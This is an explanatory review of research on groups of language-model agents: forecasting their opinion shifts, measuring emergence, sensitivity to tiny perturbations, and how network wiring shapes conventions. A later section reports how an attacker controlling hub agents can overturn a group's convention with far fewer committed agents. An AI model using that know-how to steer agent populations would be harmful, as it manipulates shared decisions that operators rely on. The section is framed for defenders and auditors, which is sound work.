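The version with one coupling assumes that friendly and unfriendly contacts influence an agent equally strongly in opposite directions, and it was sometimes no better than guessing. In rollouts, the three-coupling rule's lead over the mean-field forecast ranged from about 20 points for GPT-4o-mini on politics to 0.1 points for Gemma on mathematics with new networks. By plain accuracy, mean-field rollouts were better for Gemma and Qwen on mathematics. The best forecast therefore depends on whether its user needs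 to identify the agents that switch or to be right about most agents.

The lead also shrank when agents reconsidered at random times, as they might in a real deployment, instead of all at once. A version of the rule adapted to this case beat the prediction that nothing changes by only one or two points of plain accuracy.

The rule transferred well to other kinds of network. After fitting it to GPT-4o-mini groups on random networks, El and colleagues tested it on square grids, triangular grids and networks with a more regular pattern of ties. One-step scores ranged from 85 to 98, and rollout scores from 60 to 89. The grids may have been easier to predict because all their ties were friendly.

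El and colleagues also tried a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After refitting, the rule scored 82 on politics and 80 on mathematics when predicting one step ahead, and 70 on politics and 67 on mathematics in rollouts. They call it the best method here too, but the mean-field forecast beat it in the mathematics rollouts, with a score of 71. They ran each question once, on a single network, so the test provides little evidence about transfer.

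### Why the groups became more certain

The five agents in a group often began with divided votes, then agreed more and more over eight rounds. To explain this, El and colleagues simulated the fitted rule at 41 levels of noise, dividing h by a temperature between 0.05 and 20. They defined the critical temperature as the one where the size of the majority fluctuated most. For every model and question type, the average critical temperature was above 1, the temperature of the fitted rule. Below the critical temperature, an undecided group is unstable and a small majority grows, as in the Ising model when βJ is above 1. El and colleagues showed this only for the simulated rule. They did not push real groups across the transition, so nobody knows whether it would occur at the simulated critical temperature.

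Groups did not always keep their initial majority view. On mathematics, wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to a wrong one, and in the fitted rule friendly contacts have more influence when they hold the correct answer. On political statements, groups running on three of the four models drifted to the right. GPT-4o-mini groups started out mostly left-leaning but moved from 30% to 37% on the right. A survey of the agents before they interacted would not have revealed the direction of this drift.

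### What repeat runs reveal about the limit

El and colleagues sorted the groups into five outcome classes, according to whether they began and ended with a clear majority and whether that majority stayed the same. They ran each set-up four times with the same personas, question and network, so only the random sampling of replies differed. Runs of the same set-up often fell into different classes. If a set-up produces its most common class in 70% of runs, no forecast made before the start can be right for more than 70% of its runs. The first votes also varied between runs, so a forecaster who sees those votes might do somewhat better.

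The mix of outcomes is more realistic to predict. When El and colleagues drew opinions at random from the rule's probabilities, the simulated shares of the five classes differed from the real ones by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. The largest gap was about 10 points. The rule changed individual agents' opinions too often, but these errors mostly cancelled out across the group.

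Some set-ups were much more predictable than others. On one question, the group kept its first majority in all four runs on a random network and reversed it in all four on a square grid. The network rarely had such a clear effect.

### Why better one-step forecasts can make worse group forecasts

In a rollout, where each prediction feeds the next, the damage from errors depends on their size and on whether they point in the same direction.

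Suppose every agent in a large group will pick A with probability 0.5. One model gives half the agents a probability of 0.55 and the other half 0.45. A second model gives all of them 0.505. Log loss scores a forecast as −ln(the probability given to what happened), and the first model's excess loss over a forecast of 0.5 is about 100 times the second's. But the first model's errors cancel in the group average, while the second's add up to a slight bias towards A.

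An undecided group below its critical temperature amplifies that drift. If each round multiplies a small majority by 1.5, and the second model adds 0.01 to the average opinion m every round, the error after eight rounds is

0.01 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5⁷) ≈ 0.49

An error of half a percentage point of the group per round has grown to about 25 points if nothing slows it. If each round instead halved any majority, the error in m would never exceed 0.02.

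Igor Itkin investigated this problem in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, using 9,455 of the public recordings from *Physics of Agents*. A standard inequality limits the error in the expected value of m to

2 × √(D/2)

where D adds up the excess log loss over all agents and rounds, plus a term for correlations between agents that the rule ignores. With 32 agents, eight rounds and an excess of only 0.01 per prediction, D is at least 2.56 and the limit is about 2.3. Since m can only vary between −1 and +1, that is no limit at all. A good one-step score therefore cannot guarantee a good group forecast, and somebody has to test the group forecast directly.

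Itkin fitted simpler rules than El and colleagues did, leaving out personas and questions, and added one kind of information at a time. Including the opinions of an agent's own contacts as well as the group average lowered the log loss in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test condition. On new questions, it also reduced the average error in m by about 0.03. When both the questions and the type of network were new, the estimated reduction was 0.02 and could have been due to chance, although it became clearer once Itkin added personas and questions. Including the two previous rounds improved one-step forecasts in 15 of the 16 combinations but made no detectable difference to the group forecasts.

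Even the better rules could be far off. For Qwen on mathematics, the average error in m was about 0.49, or eight of the 32 agents. A rule with a better log loss could also have a larger error in m, most strikingly for Llama on political statements with unfamiliar networks. There, adding the contacts' opinions improved the log loss from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised the error in m from 0.42 to 0.53. A rule with no interactions had the worst log loss, 0.224, but by far the smallest error in m, 0.17. Itkin picked out this case after seeing the results, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

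### New trials and a simpler winner

Itkin then recorded new groups and used rules fitted to older questions to forecast their responses to a first set of 20 statements. Adding data from the two previous rounds made group forecasts worse for agents running on a Gemma model and better for agents running on a Qwen model. This difference is not enough to conclude that the two models use memory differently.

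To test whether the contrast would hold, Itkin fixed the rules, the scoring and 28 comparisons in advance, then ran 192 groups of 16 or 64 agents on 24 further statements. The scoring no longer used absolute error, which can reward a wrong forecast. Suppose a group ends unanimous on A (m = +1) in 90% of runs and on B (m = −1) in 10%. The true average of m is 0.8, and forecasting it gives an expected absolute error of 0.36. A forecast of +1 gives only 0.20, although it rules out the runs that end on B. Squared error ranks the two forecasts correctly, with 0.36 for the true average and 0.40 for +1.

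The contrast did not replicate for forecasts from the starting state. The uncertainty intervals for both models included zero, and the estimate for Gemma changed sign on one of the two scores. Itkin had also found that capping the rule's round counter at the highest value in its training data cut Qwen's error by 43% on the earlier statements, but this had no clear effect on the new ones.

Short recordings may have contributed to the confusion. The rules were fitted to groups that Itkin had recorded for only three updates. Through the third update, an agent's opinion two rounds ago is the same as its starting opinion, which is also used for rounds before the start. The data therefore cannot separate the effects of the two. From the fourth update, the two opinions can differ, and the forecast depends on how the fitting procedure happened to divide the effect between them.

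Past opinions did help with Qwen once the forecaster had seen the first three rounds, reducing the squared error over the next three by 12%. But a much simpler forecast did far better. Itkin's two-state model uses only two numbers from the observed rounds: how often agents on A stay there, and how often agents on B switch. If 90% of those on A stay and 30% of those on B switch, a share x on A becomes

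x′ = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x)

and settles at 75%. The model ignores contacts completely. Its squared error for Qwen was 0.0135, compared with 0.144 for a network rule that Itkin had adjusted to the same three rounds. Typical errors were therefore about 6 and 19 percentage points of the group.

The network rule may have done worse because most of its coefficients came from other questions, while both parameters of the two-state model came from the group itself. For Gemma, neither model was reliably better. No model was clearly better at forecasting from the starting state either, so the result applies mainly when a group's first rounds can be observed. In that case, it makes sense to try the two-state model before anything more elaborate.

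### Measuring emergence in recordings

Recordings can also show whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. The usual measure is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If agent 1 chooses by coin toss and agent 2 copies that choice one step later, agent 1's present choice gives one bit of information about agent 2's next choice.

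*Transfer entropy* is the information that one agent's past gives about another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past gives. In this example it is one bit from agent 1 to agent 2 and zero in the other direction, which identifies agent 2 as the follower. But it doesn't prove influence, because it would also be one bit if both agents copied the same news feed and agent 2 read it one step later.

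Measuring one source at a time can also miss joint effects. Suppose two agents choose by coin toss and a third acts only if they disagree. Knowing one of the two choices gives no information about the third agent, but knowing both determines what it does. *Partial information decomposition* covers such cases by splitting the information that two sources carry about a target:

total = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

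Information is redundant if either source alone supplies it, and synergistic if only the two together do. Here the whole bit is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose counting a system's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome of interest. They acknowledge that ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for the four parts, so an analyst has to choose a definition of redundancy, and no definition is best for every purpose.

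In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group succeeded when the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Identical agents do badly at this task. If the sum is 10 too low and all ten raise their guesses by 5, the sum becomes 40 too high.

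Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: the plain rules, the rules with a persona for each agent, and personas with an instruction to think about what the others might do. One test measured synergy between pairs of agents. Another used the group's error, V:

S = I(V now; V next) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; V next)

I stands for mutual information. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the sum of the individual guesses' separate contributions does. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled recordings, which keep the same numbers but break the connections between agents or across time.

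When results were pooled over many groups, both tests detected synergy with all three prompts. But for S, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the usual 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The score would therefore be of little use to an operator assessing a single group.

The instruction to think about others clearly changed how agents coordinated. The combined guesses of three agents carried information about the group's next error under this prompt, but almost none under the other two. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with more of both did better. Riedl notes that synergy, redundancy and performance develop together, so it is hard to tell what causes what. Riedl also describes the change as a move out of a "chaotic regime", but used mutual information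 as a stand-in for stability and did not measure a Lyapunov exponent.

Detecting this kind of structure is different from forecasting. Suppose the error in one type of group always keeps its sign from round to round, while in another it always reverses, and both signs are equally common. In both cases the present sign gives one bit of information about the next, but the correct forecasts are opposite. The number of bits measures how much can be predicted, but forecasting still requires fitting a rule and testing it on new groups. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat detection and prediction as separate kinds of claim.

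A synergy score can also miss collective behaviour that matters for safety. Suppose ten agents always act in unison, and any one agent's current choice gives one bit about the group's next move. The group's current choice gives the same bit, so S is 1 − 10 = −9, even if none of the agents would act this way alone. Riedl warns that redundancy can push the score below zero. The order parameter m would always be +1 or −1, which would be enough to detect the unison immediately.

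## Experiments that change the starting conditions slightly

When El and colleagues repeated a run with the same agents, question and network, the outcome often changed because the models drew their replies at random. Other researchers remove as much of this randomness as they can, make a very small change to the starting conditions, and check whether the group reaches a different outcome. The test matters for prediction because no forecaster knows a group's starting state exactly.

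### How identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the one with the highest score. The same request should then always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

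The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and batch size can affect the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model.

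Such tiny errors change the text only where the top two tokens have almost the same score. If the scores are 5.000 and 4.999, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order, but if they are 5 and 3, it cannot. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the difference is no longer tiny. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the differences were rare across thousands of repeated requests to OpenAI's models and clustered at a few positions.

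Models that reason at length have more chances to diverge. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such models at temperature zero on different hardware and with different batch sizes. According to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the answers diverged within about 100 tokens on almost every problem, and accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations.

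### Repeated runs of the same committee

*Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied how such differences develop in a group. Committees of five agents discussed 12 policy questions for 20 rounds each, then voted. Most questions offered three options. At each turn, an agent read the question, the last 15 arguments and a table of everyone's latest preferences. It then wrote an argument of up to 110 words and gave its preferences as three numbers that added up to 1.

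Shimao and colleagues ran each committee about 20 times with identical settings at temperature zero. The models ran on commercial servers, where small numerical errors could still make the runs differ. For each round t, they averaged the five agents' preferences in every run and calculated D(t), the average distance between pairs of runs. Their *divergence index*, modelled on the Lyapunov exponent, is the slope λ in

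ln D(t) ≈ constant + λt

fitted from round 3 to round 20. If the slope is positive, the runs drift apart and the gap doubles every ln 2 / λ rounds. The table gives the results for a question about how to organise health insurance.

| Committee | Slope per round | Gap doubles in | Growth over the 17 rounds fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 31 rounds | 1.5-fold |
| One model, five roles | 0.054 | 13 rounds | 2.5-fold |
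| Five models, no roles | 0.095 | 7 rounds | 5-fold |
| Five models, five roles | 0.052 | 13 rounds | 2.4-fold |

In committees with roles, one agent was the Chair and the others argued for welfare, rights, equity and security. Shimao and colleagues conclude that assigning roles and mixing models can each cause instability in separate ways, and that their combined effect is not simply the sum of the two.

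The evidence on roles is weaker across the full set of questions. In single-model committees at temperature zero, roles raised the slope on six of the 12 questions and lowered it on the other six, while the average slope rose from 0.025 to 0.037. The slopes are also imprecise. On one immigration question, committees with roles had slopes of 0.084, 0.088 and 0.040 at the practically identical temperatures of 0, 0.00001 and 0.0001. Those slopes differ by more than the 0.022 and 0.054 in the table do.

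The effect of mixing models is also hard to interpret, because some models were less stable than others even when every agent in the committee used the same model. On the immigration question, without roles, a committee of GPT-4.1-mini agents had a slope of 0.005 and a committee of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had a slope of 0.069. A mixed committee could therefore be unstable because it includes a less stable model, rather than because it mixes models.

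The final decisions provide clearer evidence about roles, at least on the immigration question. Across eight temperatures from 0 to 0.7, 73 of 160 runs with roles ended in a decision other than the most common one for that temperature, compared with one of 160 runs without roles.

Much of this instability came from the Chair, whose instructions were to synthesise the others' views. The Chair changed its preferred option about 2.8 times per run, while each other role averaged less than one change. When Shimao and colleagues deleted the Chair's instructions but kept the agent, the slope fell from 0.084 to 0.030 and all 20 runs reached the same decision, but a majority typically took 16 rounds to form instead of two. Deleting the instructions lowered the slope on all five questions tested, though the effect was statistically clear on only two.

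Shortening the agents' memory from 15 arguments to three lowered the slope on all four questions tested. This suggests that the shared record of the discussion helps differences grow. Shimao and colleagues did not measure whether the more stable committees made better or worse decisions.

They also tried six wordings of the immigration question that had the same meaning, running each one once. Four runs ended on one option and two on another. Runs repeated with no changes had disagreed at least as often, so this result does not show that wording made a difference. A new wording also changes more than the starting conditions, because every agent reads the question again at every turn.

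### Following one changed word

A cleaner test is to make one small change and keep everything else the same. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) did this in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, using a committee of five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. In 1,280 replays without a change, the software reproduced every reply exactly.

The researchers chose five replies and, near the start of each, selected two points where the top two tokens had almost equal scores and one where the top token scored far higher than the second. At each point, they briefly altered the internal numbers the model uses to calculate these scores, then checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. They repeated this with alterations of different sizes and directions.

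The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at near-ties (11.8%) and in none of 2,560 trials at clear-cut choices. These clear-cut trials covered only five points in the text, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of trials spread over more points. With five other policy questions, the text changed in three of 1,820 clear-cut trials, all with the largest alteration.

The 11.8% also depends on the sizes of alteration the researchers chose. Alterations as large as the model's internal state changed the text in 334 of 640 near-tie trials (52%), while those a tenth of that size or less did so in 142 of 3,200 (4%). Direction mattered too, with alterations designed to bring the top two scores closer together changing the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for those designed to push them apart. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai therefore present the alterations as a stress test and not as an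 estimate of how often real committees change course.

They then followed 15 of the redirected discussions to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the final decision was different in three. They chose these 15 because the text had already changed, so the results do not show how common such reversals are. But the experiment establishes that a brief change inside one agent can reverse a group's decision when everything else is fixed. It does not show that groups are more sensitive than single agents, because it included no comparison with an agent working alone.

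### Whether the committees are chaotic

In a chaotic system, differences grow exponentially while they are still tiny. The committee slopes do not show this, partly because the fit starts too late. When Shimao and colleagues sent one prompt to the server 20 times, about 40% to 50% of the replies varied. If two runs have a 40% chance of diverging at each reply, 8% of pairs are still identical after one round of five replies, and fewer than 1% after two. By round 3, nearly all the runs would contain different arguments.

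The fitted period is also too short to distinguish exponential growth from slower growth. The servers can introduce new errors with every reply. If these add up like the steps of a random walk, the gap grows with the square root of time. Fitting the divergence index to such a gap from round 3 to round 20 gives a slope of 0.051, almost the same as for the single-model committee with roles. A gap that grows by the same amount every round gives 0.102, more than any slope in the table. Shimao and colleagues checked one of their slopes by shuffling the order of the rounds, but this tests only whether the gap tends to widen. The gap also cannot grow indefinitely, because two sets of preferences can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart.

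The distinction affects how far ahead we can forecast. If the committees were chaotic with a slope of 0.095, reducing the initial error tenfold would extend the prediction horizon by about 24 rounds. But on the immigration question, the gap after 20 rounds was about the same at temperature zero as at 0.7, where the replies are much more random. Reducing the error apparently does little to extend the horizon unless the error becomes too small to change any token.

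Single models behave similarly. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside a small reasoning model and compared the model's internal states between pairs of runs as it wrote. In about 90% of pairs, the difference stayed small, and sometimes shrank, until the model chose different tokens in the two runs. The difference then jumped and soon stopped growing. Exponential curves fitted these differences poorly, so Jaca and colleagues supplemented the Lyapunov exponent with a more robust measure, the number of tokens before the two outputs first differed. They still regard the jumps as a sign of chaos, along with patterns in the internal states that resemble those of known chaotic systems.

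They also limited how much recent text the model could use. When the limit was intermediate, the altered prompt could fall outside it before any token changed, and the two runs then never diverged. Shorter memory may have stabilised the committees partly for a similar reason, though this has not been tested.

Very small changes may also disappear completely. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, altered the inputs of two language models and found three ranges:

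- The smallest changes vanished in rounding and left the output exactly the same.
- Somewhat larger ones set off rounding errors that swamped the original change.
- Above that, the model responded to the change itself.

Islam and colleagues also created a near-tie between two tokens and mapped which one won as they varied the input in steps of 10^−10. About 16% of neighbouring points had different winners. More precise arithmetic moved the boundaries between the three ranges but did not remove them. A Lyapunov exponent describes what happens to errors as they become infinitely small, but here the smallest errors vanish. This happens in any computer simulation of a chaotic system, so it does not rule out chaos.

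Evidence for chaos is much stronger in loops that feed a model an average of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. The state of such a loop can vary smoothly, which allowed Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, to calculate Lyapunov exponents from the model itself. Some settings produced repeating text and others produced positive exponents, which indicate chaos. Changing only how the software grouped its calculations altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic loops also separated at the rate their exponents predicted.

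Language models can therefore produce chaos, but Jones points out that ordinary text generation is a different system. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, adds that a conversation whose full text keeps growing never returns to an earlier state, which limits how far the standard theory applies. Nobody has shown that the committees are chaotic in the strict sense, so they are better described as systems that are sensitive to small changes and branch when a choice is close.

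### What an auditor can learn from a stability test

An auditor can measure how often a small change alters a decision without determining whether the group is chaotic. The first step is to measure how much undisturbed runs differ from each other. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed GPT-4o-mini its own output and sometimes inserted other text. After a 400-token insertion, about 67% of runs ended differently from an undisturbed run. But two undisturbed runs ended differently about 35% of the time, so the insertion accounted for only about 32 percentage points. Kaplanski also recommends checking whether a change lasts, because some runs move away and later return.

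If 20 runs of a committee all reach the same decision, the auditor can be 95% confident only that other decisions occur in less than about 14% of runs.

Deterministic software removes the variation between repeats, so investigators can replay an incident exactly. But it can hide how fragile a decision is. Suppose a committee of agents is almost equally likely to choose A or B, depending on trivial details. A deterministic version may choose A every time an auditor repeats the test, then choose B when a customer phrases the question differently. The auditor therefore needs to vary the wording as well as repeat the run.

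Someone with access to the model's internals can look for weak points more directly. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai suggest keeping records that allow exact replay, testing near-ties in text that later agents will rely on, and following any changed discussion to the end. An outside auditor who can only send requests is limited to repeating and rewording them.

Some features of a discussion may remain predictable even when its exact words are not. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes debates on 20 controversial topics in which two copies of the same model tended to end in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. An auditor could therefore find that a group's general style is stable while its decisions are not. A group can also make the same wrong decision every time, so the auditor has to assess the quality of its decisions separately.

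All the committees in these experiments had five agents. Group size changed the outcome in both the naming games and the majority experiment, so the auditor should repeat a stability test with the number of agents the developer plans to deploy.

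## Experiments that change who is connected to whom

In the five-agent committees, every agent could read the others' arguments. Thousands of agents cannot all talk to one another, so a full-size test also has to reproduce who is in contact with whom. Researchers find out how much these connections matter by changing the network while keeping the agents the same.

### The same agents on four networks

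Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the naming game in which two agents try to pick the same word. In place of live agents, they reused Flint and colleagues' tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, which allowed them to simulate groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, with 1,000 runs per set-up (300 for the largest groups). They compared four networks:

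- **Fully connected:** any agent can meet any other.
- **Hub network:** agents have 8.6 contacts on average, but some have up to 100 and about half have only four or five.
- **Nearly equal network:** agents have 4.8 contacts on average, and few have many more.
- **Equal network:** every agent has exactly four contacts, chosen at random.

With GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, agreement generally came fastest when everyone was connected, followed by the hub network, the nearly equal network and the equal network. On the equal network, QwQ agents choosing between "she" and "he" took 12 times as long as when fully connected, but only 1.3 times as long for another pair of words. When each agent had 16 random contacts instead of four, no QwQ pair took more than 1.8 times as long as with full connection. Sixteen of the 9,999 possible contacts were therefore enough to give most of the speed of full connection,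 as the theory of random networks would suggest. Llama was an exception, with three word pairs reversing the usual order and three showing no clear effect of the network.

The network rarely changed which word won. Every run reached agreement in 42 combinations of model and word pair. In 40 of these, the same word won most runs on every network and at every group size. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Fully connected groups of 10,000 always settled on "she", but groups on the equal network settled on "he" 95% of the time. "Tall" won at least 99.5% of fully connected runs, while "short" won at least 94.5% of runs on the equal network. Both reversals became more consistent as the groups grew, so chance does not explain them. A developer who tested these agents in fully connected groups would usually have predicted the right word, but would have been almost certain of the wrong one in these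 two cases.

### What constant reshuffling isolates

A network determines how often each agent interacts, but it also makes the same neighbours meet repeatedly, so their memories become similar. To separate these effects, Passaro and colleagues ran a control that reshuffled all the links before every encounter while keeping each agent's number of contacts the same. Effects that remain after reshuffling come from the numbers of contacts, while those that disappear depend on having lasting neighbours.

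The control had its clearest result with Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old". Fully connected groups of 1,000 or more never agreed. On the equal and nearly equal networks, every run ended in agreement, even with 100,000 agents, but none did when the links kept changing. Lasting neighbours were therefore necessary for agreement. This is easiest to see on the equal network, where reshuffling makes every agent equally likely to meet any other, as in a fully connected group.

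Sparse links did not bring every group to agreement. For "more" and "less", another pair tested with Llama, only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents agreed on the equal network, and no larger group agreed on any network. With 200 agents, however, agreement took an average of 87 rounds on the equal network and about 189,000 when everyone was connected. Flint and colleagues' eigenvalue test assumes that any two agents can meet, so it cannot rule out agreement on a sparse network.

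When a group would have agreed anyway, keeping the same neighbours tended to slow agreement, probably because neighbours who have agreed among themselves hold out against the rest of the group. On the hub network, reshuffling neighbours sped up agreement in 31 of the 42 combinations and slowed it in only three. The median reduction in time to agreement was 14% overall and 45% for the ten slowest combinations.

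### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

Once a group has agreed on a word, a committed minority may still replace it by always using another. The *critical mass* is the smallest share of committed agents that succeeds. In the standard naming game, if 5% of agents are committed to A and everyone else starts on B, about 89% of the group stays on B. If more than roughly 10% are committed, the mostly-B state disappears in a fold bifurcation and everyone else adopts A.

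*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites other models in which the critical mass is as high as 40%. It also cites a laboratory experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25%, and observations of real societies that range from 0.3% for some changes in language and behaviour to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

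Ashery and colleagues then measured the critical mass in groups of language-model agents. They gave 24 or 48 agents a memory full of successful encounters with one word and added committed agents that always used the other. The critical mass ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2 70B (16 agents in 24, a majority). Much of the variation depended on which word was being replaced. Groups that started with empty memories favoured one word of each pair, and replacing that "strong" word took more committed agents than replacing the "weak" one. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weak word without any committed agents.

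These thresholds also depend on how long Ashery and colleagues waited. For three of the four models, they counted a minority as successful only if it overturned the convention within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded later.

In those groups any agent could meet any other, so it made no difference which agents were committed. Passaro and colleagues tested whether the position of the committed agents matters on a network. They ran each set-up 200 times with 10,000 agents and looked for the share of committed agents at which half the runs switched to the new word. The table gives the medians for the hub network.

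| Position of the committed agents | Critical mass | Number among 10,000 | Chance that a given contact is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 260 | 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | 1,600 | 16% |
| Fewest contacts | 34.9% | 3,490 | 17% |

An attacker who controls the hubs therefore needs about one-sixth as many agents as one who controls random agents. The last column, derived from the network's distribution of contacts, suggests why. The 260 best-connected agents have about as many links as 1,600 random agents or 3,490 poorly connected ones, so the other agents meet a committed agent about equally often in all three cases. The same is true on the nearly equal network, where the medians were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4% of agents but about 13% of contacts in each case. For a rough estimate, a defender should count the share of links that an attacker could control as well as the share of agents.

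This pattern holds for the medians, but individual cases can differ. For QwQ with "husband" and "wife", in the direction that was easier to overturn, the critical mass was 7%, 22% and 39% of agents, or about 29%, 22% and 19% of contacts. Critical mass also varied enormously between conventions. Some Llama conventions were overturned by between 1 and 32 committed agents in 10,000, and two collapsed with none. Three QwQ conventions survived until nearly everyone was committed. Because of such cases, the mean critical mass for hubs was 9%, or 900 agents, more than three times the median.

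Testing a fully connected group can make a convention seem harder to overturn than it is. With Phi-4, overturning the strong word took a median of 2,880 randomly placed agents out of 10,000 when everyone was connected, but only 1,280 on the equal network. GPT-4o showed the same tendency whichever word was established, and QwQ showed it when the weak word was established. The pattern reversed for Llama's strong words, which took 2,370 agents to overturn when everyone was connected and 3,070 on the equal network. Developers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to results from fully connected tests.

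The simulations also leave out several things that could change these numbers. The links were fixed in the main experiments, whereas real agents may find new contacts. The agents chose between only two words, and with more options an attacker may be able to move the group in stages through an intermediate word. The agents were stored tables that held five encounters and did not record who the partner was. A live agent with a longer memory might notice that one contact never changes its word and start to ignore it.

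### Direct tests of small-world wiring

None of these four networks is a small world, because their random links form few clusters. In theory, adding a few shortcuts to a clustered network should greatly speed up agreement while leaving most of the clusters intact.

In *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the connections between agents in debates, in which agents answer a question, read their contacts' answers and revise their own. Eight GPT-4o-mini agents worked on science questions from ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA and on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers compared a fully connected group, a ring, a ring with a small fraction of its links rewired, and a random network with new links in every round.

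The random network was the most accurate and the cheapest across several tasks. The small-world network was almost as accurate and cost slightly more. On GSM8K, its agents moved towards agreement more smoothly than those on the ring or the random network, and Wang and colleagues conclude that small-world wiring stabilises debate. They show this only as curves and do not quantify the gain. They also tested only one level of rewiring, so they could not tell whether stability peaks between the ring and the random network.

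The comparison with the random network is also confounded, because the random links changed every round while the small-world links stayed fixed. The debates may have been smoother because agents kept the same neighbours. Comparing the small-world network with a fixed random one would show whether this is the cause. Eight agents are also too few for much of a small-world effect. If each agent on the ring has two contacts, the average chain is only 2.3 links long, so shortcuts can't shorten it much. Such a ring has no clustering to preserve, because an agent's two contacts are not linked to each other.

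In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents play the naming game with ten letters. Every agent had three contacts, but the researchers arranged the links in eight different ways. Four of the networks had little clustering and mostly short chains of links between agents, while the other four had more clustering and longer chains. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 encounters, for a total of 432 runs.

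Clustered networks ended with more competing letters, as the theory predicts, because separate clusters settled on different ones. Longer memory also left more letters in use on both kinds of network, but its effect on speed depended on the network. The table gives the average number of encounters before the number of letters in use stopped changing much.

| Network | Memory of 2 encounters | Memory of 10 encounters |
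|---|---|---|
| Little clustering | 419 | 615 |
| More clustering | 926 | 190 |

In a cluster, an agent keeps meeting partners who use the same letter, and a longer memory lets that evidence build up, whereas with little clustering it preserves conflicting evidence. These groups had settled into lasting disagreement, so the 190 encounters do not indicate fast agreement. Agents that linked different clusters also mismatched with their partners more often than agents inside a cluster did, so when an operator sees a well-connected agent doing badly, the cause may be a disagreement between groups.

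The experiment cannot separate the effects of clustering from those of chain length, because the two mostly rose together and none of the eight networks is a small world. More runs on the same eight networks would make their averages more precise but would not show how other networks behave.

In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) found a sharper effect in a larger group. Fifty agents on a ring each estimated a time of day. In every round, each agent saw its nearest neighbours' estimates and had to give equal weight to its own previous estimate and to theirs. Going around the ring, the starting estimates covered the 24-hour clock once, so neighbours began about half an hour apart.

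In ordinary averaging, a connected group always agrees eventually, but disagreement can last when agents average times on a clock face. An agent at noon stays there if its neighbours on one side are earlier and those on the other side are later by the same amount, because the average is still noon. When GPT-5 mini agents reasoned with low or medium effort, all 20 rings remained in this state, with neighbours close together and the whole group spread over 24 hours. With minimal effort, the agents followed the averaging instruction less closely and the results varied more.

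When Hirota and colleagues rewired the ring at random, keeping each agent's number of contacts the same, the group agreed in all 25 runs, across three families of models. This supports the prediction that long-range links can make agreement possible where it was not before. But they rewired the whole network, so the result does not show that a few shortcuts would be enough. The starting order also favoured the spread-out state. With the estimates shuffled, the two medium-effort rings tested both still ended up spread around the clock, but two runs are too few to tell how often this happens.

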